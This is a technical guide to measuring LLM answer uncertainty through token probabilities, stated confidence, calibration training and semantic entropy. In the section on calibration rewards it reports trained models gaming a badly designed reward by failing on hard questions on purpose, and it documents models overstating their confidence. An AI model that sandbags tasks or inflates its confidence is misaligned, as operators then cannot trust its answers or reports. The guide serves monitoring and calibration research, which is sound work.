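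Entropy and margin both measure how probability is divided among the possible tokens at one position, but they can give opposite indications of doubt. If the date has a probability of 0.30 and its alternatives have 0.28, 0.25 and 0.17, the margin is only 0.02 and the entropy is 1.37. If the remaining 0.70 is instead spread over 70 tokens at 0.01 each, the margin rises to 0.29, which suggests less doubt, while the entropy rises to 3.58, which suggests more. Entropy also requires the whole distribution. In the second case, a monitor that receives only the top 20 tokens would be missing more than half of the probability.

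The margin can also mislead when the system samples. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* points out that the token the model writes may differ from the top candidate. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.6 and the system draws the runner-up at 0.3, the margin of 0.3 suggests confidence, but in a token that isn't in the answer. A monitor should therefore always record the probability of the token written.

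### Doubt about facts and doubt about wording

Every measure that combines the whole answer would have given the same result if "opened" had been the token at 0.30, even though its probability might have been low only because "opened" competed with "was completed" and "dates from". Restricting the calculation to the date removes most of this noise. Some remains because the model may split its probability between equivalent wordings, such as "1912" and "the year 1912", or "TV" and "television".

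*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to add together the probabilities of alternative wordings. Before scoring any answers, the method sorts the model's vocabulary once into clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, the vectors that represent each token in the model. Then, at each position in an answer, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster as the one written. It also counts tokens that begin the same stretch of text, such as "tele" when the answer says "television". If "television" and "TV" are in the same cluster and have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, their combined probability is 0.95. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of the combined probabilities at each position.

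They tested this on six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. Averaged over the models, the AUROC scores were:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Adding tokens that begin the same text | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Adding tokens from the same cluster | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
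| Adding both | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The gains are modest, and results vary more between question sets than between methods. Plain probability already does well on TriviaQA, where little of the remaining error comes from wording. The correction also requires the model's embeddings, so customers of closed models can't use it.

Clustering also carries a risk, because the method assigns each token to one cluster regardless of context. Cao and colleagues mention this problem for words with several meanings, but numbers may be a worse problem for a monitor. Tokens for neighbouring years probably have similar embeddings, and if the method put "1912" and "1913" in the same cluster, it would count a disagreement about the date as agreement. The clusters for digits and names are therefore worth checking first.

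Claim Conditioned Probability, an earlier method, uses a separate model to check which alternative tokens would change the claim's meaning. This adds running time, which Cao and colleagues' method cut by an average of 98% with competitive accuracy.

TokenSAR, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2024, weights tokens by relevance. It removes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning of the text changes, and gives the largest weights to the tokens whose removal changes it most. If the date gets a weight of 0.55 and the other nine tokens get 0.05 each, the weighted geometric mean of the ten-token answer is 0.51, compared with 0.87 unweighted. The weighting automates the manual second step of the procedure but requires a second model to compare meanings.

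### What post-training does to the numbers

A token probability of 0.9 would be easy to use if nine in ten answers with that probability were right. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, encourages something close to this. The training loss is the negative log probability of the actual next token, so if a context continues with "A" 60% of the time and "B" otherwise, the model minimizes its average loss by giving "A" a probability of 0.6.

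Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, often rewards the answer instead of the probability. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and "A" is right 60% of the time and "B" 40%. A model that answers "A" with probability $q$ expects

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$$

points, which is largest when $q$ is 1. Training of this kind pushes the probability of "A" towards 1 while the chance that "A" is right stays at 0.6.

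Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six open models released in both a base version (pretraining only) and an instruction-tuned version. They asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and read the probabilities of the letters A to D. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once inside its chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's.

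| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

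On average, the tuned models with templates were about 5 points more accurate than the base models, but their ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.06 for the base models. Most of that increase came from the tuning, and the template added only about 0.03. In all three families, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, with accuracy and ECE that add up to about 1, as they would if it gave nearly every answer it chose a probability close to 1.

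The experiment measured only calibration, so a tuned model's probabilities may still rank its answers well. But the operator can't take a threshold of 0.9 from common sense, or keep an old threshold after changing models. Ou and colleagues found that larger models within the families they tested produced lower uncertainty estimates by every method, so a threshold fitted to a small model is likely to flag too few answers from a larger one. Some of that drop is justified, since larger models also tend to be right more often, but the operator needs labelled answers to measure how much.

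### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer. By the time they reach the final sentence, the reasoning already contains the conclusion, and the last tokens more or less copy it. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $a$ an answer, the probability that the model gives answer $a$ at all is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

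but the token probabilities of the final answer show only $p(a \mid x, r)$ for the one chain that the model happened to write. Suppose half the chains conclude that the bridge opened in 1912 and half that it opened in 1913, and each final answer copies its chain with a probability of 0.99. The monitor reads 0.99 every time, although the model gives that year in only half of its runs.

When a model reasons before answering, the uncertainty missing from the answer's token probabilities lies somewhere in the reasoning, where it is hard to measure. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, most of them choices of wording, so their average probability is a poor measure of uncertainty about the answer. The lowest probability may fall on an unimportant phrase, or on a mistake that the model corrects two lines later. Providers also often withhold the reasoning tokens' probabilities. Running the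 model several times and comparing the answers, as semantic entropy does, gives a more direct estimate of $p(a \mid x)$, the probability of answer $a$ given prompt $x$, but takes several times as much computation.

Turning off reasoning makes the answer tokens' probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty again, but the model may then get more of the hard questions wrong. This trade-off can be worthwhile for sorting support messages, but it usually isn't for calculations with several steps.

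### Which providers return log probabilities

Providers have been withdrawing this signal as they move to reasoning models. As of December 2026 the position is roughly this:

| Models | Log probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning switched off |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning switched off, according to users, with faults |
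| Google Gemini 3 series | No |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | Conflicting reports, and closed to new users |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | Unconfirmed |
| Custom models imported into Amazon Bedrock | Yes |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | Yes |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra has no log probabilities. The other three GPT-6 models in the table do offer it. The guide implies, but doesn't state, that they then return log probabilities, so a developer should send a test request. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model, for focused, high-volume tasks, where log probabilities are most useful.

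The best evidence for the older models comes from customers. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting the log probability of the written token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The tests for *Why Don't You Know?* got none from GPT-5.4, so the settings evidently matter. Requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed with a server error, which rules out calculating the margin or the entropy.

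Google added log probabilities to Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread reported that 2.5 had stopped returning them too. Since 18 September, Google (2026) has limited the 2.5 models to people who were already using them. Google Cloud's list of generation parameters once had a section on log probabilities, but *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a Japanese version that uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in an example, has none.

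Anthropic's API offered no log probabilities in 2025. Customers of Anthropic, xAI and Mistral should check the current API reference before planning a monitor that uses log probabilities. Amazon Bedrock has added them for models that customers import, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock* describes.

The signal can also disappear from a running system. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* found that requests which had previously worked began failing with an error. The figures can also go missing without an error. OpenAI's models returned a successful response with no figures when a request asked for alternatives but not for the log probabilities themselves. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got an empty list whenever Structured Outputs, which forces the answer into a fixed format,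 was on.

If the list of token probabilities is empty, a carelessly written monitor would give the answer the highest possible confidence, because the product of no numbers is 1. A monitor should treat missing probabilities as a fault and send the answer for review.

A customer who can't see a closed model's token probabilities can pass its answer to an open model and read that model's probabilities instead. These measure how predictable the answer is to the open model, which may be much less accurate on the subject.

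### A customer-support trial in 2024

Gusto, an American payroll and personnel software company, tested token probabilities as a signal on its own traffic when access to them was easier to get. ZenML's *Using Token Log-Probabilities to Detect and Filter LLM Hallucinations in Customer Support* (2024) summarises the trial. Gusto's system used the company's internal documents to answer customers' questions, such as how to add a contractor. The engineers ran 1,000 questions through it and averaged the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. Support experts then labelled each answer as good or bad.

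In the most confident group, 76% of the answers were good, compared with 45% in the least confident group. An answer from the least confident group was a little over twice as likely to be bad (55% against 24%). This helps in deciding which answers a person should read first, but someone should still read the most confident answers before they are sent out, since about one in four of them was bad.

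The low-scoring answers tended to be vague or broad, and more often ignored instructions, such as to include sources. Low scores therefore marked poor answers in general as well as false ones, which suited Gusto's purpose. The trial averaged over whole answers, the method that hid the doubtful date, so a score taken from the decisive tokens might have done better. Gusto found that changing the prompt shifted the scores, so the thresholds had to be reset after each change.

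### Tasks that suit the signal

Token probabilities are most useful for classification, because the answer is one label from a fixed list and wording hardly affects them. Suppose a model that sorts support messages gives "billing" 0.48, "refund" 0.46 and "technical" 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.95, gives about 0.51 for "billing" and 0.48 for "refund", a nearly even choice. The labels should begin with different tokens. If two labels are "refund_request" and "refund_status", their shared first token may get 0.99 while the uncertainty appears only in later tokens, so a monitor that reads only the first token will miss it.

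Token probabilities also work for extraction, such as copying an amount from an invoice into a form, for similar reasons. The monitor should score each field separately and leave out brackets and field names, which are nearly certain and raise the average. Some errors will still have high probabilities. Once the model starts copying the delivery date instead of the invoice date, the remaining digits are easy to predict, so most of the evidence of the error is in the field's first token or two.

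Short factual answers are the next easiest to monitor, as the AUROC scores of 0.72 to 0.87 for plain probability suggest. Long answers are much harder because they contain several claims, one of which may be false, and hundreds of tokens whose probabilities depend mostly on style. The monitor has to split each answer into claims and score them separately, and even then a low score may mean only that the question had several good answers.

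Token probabilities don't reveal an error that the model has learned well, whichever tokens or formula are used. If its training text gave the wrong year for the bridge often enough, the model assigns "1912" a probability of 0.98, like the words around it, and the answer passes every measure based on these probabilities.

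## Asking the model how confident it is

When a provider returns no token probabilities, a monitor can still ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The reply is self-reported confidence, which papers also call verbalized or linguistic confidence. Any model that follows instructions can give this estimate, which applies to the answer as a whole, regardless of its wording.

### Ways to ask

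The cheapest method is to request a percentage along with the answer, by adding a sentence like this to the prompt:

> After your answer, write "Confidence:" and a whole number from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that the answer is correct.

The monitor can also make a separate call, which sends the finished answer back for assessment:

> Question: In what year did the bridge open?
> Proposed answer: 1912
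> How likely is it that the proposed answer is correct? Reply only with a whole number from 0 to 100.

In either case, the prompt can ask the model to choose from a list of phrases instead of giving a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so that "high" became 0.83. The even spacing is a convention, so answers marked "high" are not necessarily right 83% of the time.

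Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. The monitor asks the model whether the proposed answer is true or false, then reads the probability of the token "true" instead of the reply itself. This avoids much of the noise from wording, because the model chooses only one word. But if the model reasons before it replies, the probability mostly reflects the conclusion of that one chain of reasoning, as it does with ordinary answers.

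| Way of asking | Extra cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with the answer | A few tokens | The application's own prompt has to change |
| Percentage in a separate call | A second call that rereads the question, the answer and any documents | Delay |
| Fixed phrases | The same as for a percentage | Only a few possible values |
| P(True) | A second call, with one token of output | Needs token probabilities |

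Someone without access to token probabilities can approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question ten times and taking the share of "true" replies, but ten calls cost about as much as more direct ways of measuring disagreement.

### How far the numbers miss

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote a benchmark specifically for stated percentages. In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning, a quarter exact arithmetic, and a quarter the recall of one particular word from a well-known text. Nobody could know the answers to the rest without direct access to the thing in question, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave a letter from A to D and a probability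 from 0 to 100.

A model that guesses at random and always states 25% is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is

$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.25)^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, because it gave nearly every answer a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and was often wrong when its confidence was high. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random baseline, including some with reasonable accuracy.

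A low Brier score partly reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, and a model with that accuracy that stated 82.7% confidence every time would score 0.143. Gemini's actual score was 0.103, so its percentages helped separate right answers from wrong ones. This separation is easier on the benchmark than it would be on live traffic, because a model can get much of the improvement just by giving lower confidence on the kiosk question, where its answer is a guess.

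More reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high. In every family, the larger model of a generation also scored better than the smaller one. These models all have successors now, but newer models still overstate their confidence. In an agentic test from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and got 81% to 83% of them right.

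The size of the error depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 slightly older models and found that they stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers gave models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true chance from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' stated chance averaged 34% and the true chance was 10%. For the 20-year margin, the figures were 81% and 92%.

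The models adjusted their confidence in the right direction but not far enough, as people also do. An operator who checks stated percentages on easy questions will therefore overestimate how reliable they are on hard ones. The five reasoning models did much better than the rest on the life-expectancy task, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated and true chances, against 0.48 for the others. But the prompts in this task include a margin in years that indicates how hard the question is, and most questions come with no such indication.

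### Odds on unsolved problems

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model how confident it was that it could solve extremely hard problems. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with odds for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or not soundly stated, which left 87. The model settled nine of these, with proofs or counterexamples checked in the proof language Lean.

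| Stated odds | Problems | Mean stated odds | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The stated odds averaged 61.7%, but the actual success rate was 10.3%. The stated odds imply about 54 solutions, six times the actual number. The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that putting 50% on every problem would have scored.

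The model's odds were more useful for ranking the problems than as estimates of its chance of success. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). But there were only nine successes, so the AUROC is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems shared a method of proof.

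The design probably makes the model's stated odds look less accurate than they would on problems someone else had chosen. The model selected conjectures it had rated highly, and picking the highest of many rough estimates tends to select ones that are too high. Predicting whether a proof can be found is also harder than judging a finished answer, which is what monitoring usually requires. The result is still a warning for anyone who uses stated odds to plan a budget or promise a delivery date.

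### Stated and internal confidence

A model's self-reported confidence would be a good substitute for token probabilities if the two rose and fell together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested this in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered questions from ten tasks and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. For the eight classification tasks, the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave its chosen label. For the two tasks with free-form answers, they compared it with semantic entropy.

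Across the classification settings, the correlation between the two on individual answers averaged 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in one therefore account for about 2% of the variation in the other. Averaging each model's scores on each task first raises the correlation to 0.48, but most of that comes from instruction-tuned models tending to have higher values of both kinds than base models. Among the tuned models alone, the correlation of the averages was about zero. The relevant figure for a monitor is 0.135, because a monitor has to choose between individual answers.

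The match is poor partly because the ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Smaller base models mostly gave an 8 or a 10, and tuned models often had both ratings and probabilities close to the maximum. Two numbers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly, even if one depends on the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the self-report as a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same number.

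When a model's stated confidence clusters on a few values, a monitor can do less with it, even when those values are somewhat informative. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. It states 95% confidence for 810 of its right answers and 70 of its wrong ones, and 80% for the rest. The 80% group contains 120 answers, 30 of them wrong. Flagging this group is worthwhile because a quarter of its answers are wrong, compared with a tenth overall. But a reviewer with time to check only 50 can't use the stated confidence to choose among the 120, and the other 70 errors are among the 880 answers marked 95%.

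The wording of the prompt changes the ratings without making them more informative. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question, the models stated higher confidence, and their ratings matched the token probabilities less well. Asking the models to reflect their internal probabilities made no significant difference. The examples in the prompt mattered somewhat. The models' scores collapsed towards a single value if every example showed the same confidence score, and stayed more spread out if the example scores differed slightly.

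A finer confidence scale also preserves more information. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence phrases raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

Token probabilities are often badly calibrated, so stated confidence that matches them poorly isn't necessarily a worse predictor of errors. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better. In the tests for *Why Don't You Know?*, stated confidence also ranked answers to single-answer questions about as well as semantic entropy did, with much less computation. If two signals each predict some errors and are only weakly correlated, a monitor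 benefits from using both. For example, it can flag answers with high stated confidence and low token probability, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### Ownership bias

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with one of its four options, and asked how likely that option was to be right. They put the same option either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's message. The models were more confident when the option was in the assistant's turn, and this held for each way the researchers asked about confidence.

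| Way of asking | Added confidence, six open models | Added ECE, six open models | Added confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
| Fixed phrases | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The effect varies widely between models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on open-ended questions, averaging 7.5 points for P(True) and nearly 20 points for phrases. Chat models are known for agreeing with their users, which would have produced the opposite result.

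The remedy is to ask for the model's confidence in a separate call and put the answer in the user's message, as in the second sample prompt above. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it only reduces overconfidence and doesn't eliminate it. Only one of the four options is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the model was asked, the totals averaged about 200% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

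Some of the extra confidence may be justified in ordinary use. If a model actually chose an answer, that is evidence for the answer, because models choose right answers more often than chance. In the experiment, the researchers had planted the answers, three quarters of them wrong, so that evidence was false. They also measured calibration, not ranking, so the remedy may do no more than rescaling the scores using labelled answers would. Running both versions of the prompt on the same answers and comparing their AUROC would show whether the remedy also improves ranking.

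P(True) was both the best calibrated and the least biased of the three methods. For the tuned models with their chat templates, its ECE averaged 0.29, against 0.50 for phrases and 0.61 for percentages. These errors are large partly because so many of the test's options are wrong. A model that gave 100% for every option would have an ECE of 0.75.

### Training a model to report its confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a reasoning model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

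$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p\left[1 - (1 - q)^2\right] - (1 - p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The term $(q - p)^2$ is zero only when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance $p$ of being right. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report gets the best expected score. The other term, $p^2$, grows with the chance of being right, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

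The balance between the two parts of the reward matters, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the best possible reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with only the Brier penalty, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

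Doubling the penalty causes a subtler problem. An honest model's expected reward becomes $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so deliberate failure earns more reward than an honest attempt, but only on hard questions. On the hardest questions of one set, the model that Tan and colleagues trained with the doubled penalty got 10% right, compared with 21% after ordinary training and 20% with the RLCR reward. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who checked only calibration would have missed the drop in accuracy.

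Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They tested both copies on other kinds of question as well.

| Training and test questions | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, ordinary reward | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on the same | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
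| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, tested on the same | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of ordinary training in all four comparisons. The gain in calibration only partly transferred to new tasks. An ECE of 0.21 is about half the ECE from ordinary training, but it still means that confidence and accuracy differ by 21 points on average. Ranking ability transferred almost completely from HotpotQA and less well from mathematics. On the new tasks, the model was often so confident in contradictory answers to the same question that its confidence in them added up to more than 100%.

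Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, though the analysis required about twice as many tokens.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later found a weakness in RLCR. Training Qwen3-8B with this method lowered the ECE but did not raise the AUROC. Before the training, the model stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than one answer in twenty. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding what it produces, so a confidence level it almost never states gets almost no feedback. The model learned to shift between a few high values, which can correct its average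 confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only about 10% lower.

Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, perhaps because they started with a base model, whose stated confidence may have been less fixed.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement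 learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

Other successors to RLCR change how the confidence is trained or read. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) rewards the reasoning and the stated number separately, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states while it is still reasoning. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, give up the written number altogether, because they found that it collapsed to a handful of values even after training for calibration. They reserve two tokens, $H$ and $L$, and compute the confidence as

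$$c = \frac{p(H)}{p(H) + p(L)}$$

This is in effect a trained version of P(True). It can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly rather than through a reward. A customer could use it only if the provider returned the probabilities of those tokens or the resulting score.

Training can also teach a model to judge a question before answering it, which helps avoid bad answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Prompting alone was unreliable. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the macro F1 score, which combines how well the model identifies the problems it can solve and those it can't, from 0.51 to 0.80. Comparing five sampled answers reached 0.78 on the same test, but the model had to write all five,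 while the trained model decided in about 150 tokens. Reinforcement learning did not change the model's ability to solve the problems, but training it to imitate the correct decisions instead removed most of that ability.

These experiments on small open models show that developers can improve self-reports, but a customer can't infer from the results how a particular commercial model was trained.

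### Whether to use self-reports

The main reasons to ask a model for its confidence are practical. A percentage takes a few tokens, and asking for one works with models such as GPT-6 Astra that return no log probabilities. The method also seems to be improving. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. Asking for confidence made older models, such as GPT-4.1, somewhat less accurate. Newer flagship models lost no accuracy, and their verdicts agreed better with their stated confidence.

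One problem is that the confidence number comes from the same model as the answer and tends to share its errors. A model that has learned the wrong year for the bridge will probably also rate that year as very likely, even when it is presented as the user's answer. Overconfidence is also worst on hard questions, where an operator most needs the warning. The number also depends on the prompt and the model version, so editing the assistant's instructions can shift every score without changing accuracy.

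A model's self-reported confidence is worth collecting as one signal for deciding which answers to check first, but it is a poor reason to let an answer through unchecked. There is moderate but fairly consistent evidence that it helps rank answers by how likely they are to be right, and strong evidence against reading a stated 95% as a 95% chance of being right. Where token probabilities are available, P(True) is the better choice because its scores cluster less and it has the smallest ownership bias. Otherwise, asking for a score from 0 to 100 in a separate call keeps the most detail. The operator should keep the wording of that request the same and treat any change as a new signal that needs new tests.

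A few hundred logged confidence scores are enough to check for the worst problems before anyone labels the answers. If most of the scores are the same number, no threshold can separate the answers that share it. An answer with a missing or unreadable score should go to review, as should one with missing token probabilities.

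## Sampling several answers and measuring disagreement

Token probabilities and stated confidence both come from a single answer. A monitor can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. This method requires only the text of the answers, and it captures uncertainty that arises while the model reasons.

The hard part is deciding whether two answers differ in meaning, because a monitor that compares them word for word would flag a model that only changed its phrasing.

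### Semantic entropy step by step

The usual solution is to group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Three of them had described an earlier version in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method has four steps.

1. Sample. Ask the model the same question about ten times with sampling switched on. Farquhar and colleagues also took one answer with almost no randomness, and this was the answer they wanted to judge.
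2. Test pairs of answers for mutual entailment. A separate model decides whether answer A, read together with the question, implies answer B, and whether B implies A. If both hold, the answers have the same meaning.
3. Group by meaning. Take the answers in turn and compare each with one member of every existing group. It joins the group it matches, or starts a new one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

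$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{i} P(C_i) \ln P(C_i)$$

Here $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$. If the monitor has token probabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise, it uses each group's share of the samples. This second version, called discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well.

Suppose the question is where a composer was born, and ten samples give Vienna six times, Salzburg three times and Graz once. The discrete version gives

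$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Some papers use base 2, which gives 1.30 bits for the same split, so an operator who copies a threshold from a paper should check the base. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers of "Vienna" give 0 even if the composer was born elsewhere.

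Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.698 for P(True). Those models are now well out of date, but the comparison is still good evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps.

The entailment step also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't imply the day, so the method put the answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. If a general-purpose model compares the answers, its prompt can specify how much detail matters.

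### Scoring sentences and individual answers

Semantic entropy is calculated from all the sampled answers to a question, so it is the same whichever answer the user receives. In the composer example it is 0.90 for both "Vienna" and "Graz". A monitor should therefore also record the share of samples that agree with the answer being sent, which is 0.6 for Vienna and 0.1 for Graz.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applies this idea to each sentence of a longer text. The monitor samples several more texts from the same prompt, then checks whether each one supports the sentence. If three of ten samples support it, the sentence scores 0.7, where higher means more doubtful. The check can rely on shared words, similar embeddings, questions about the text, an entailment model, or a prompt that asks a language model for a yes or no. The prompt worked best, but it needs a separate call to compare each sentence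 with each sample, so a text of 20 sentences with ten samples takes 200 calls. A sentence's score is also hard to interpret when the sentence mixes true and false claims.

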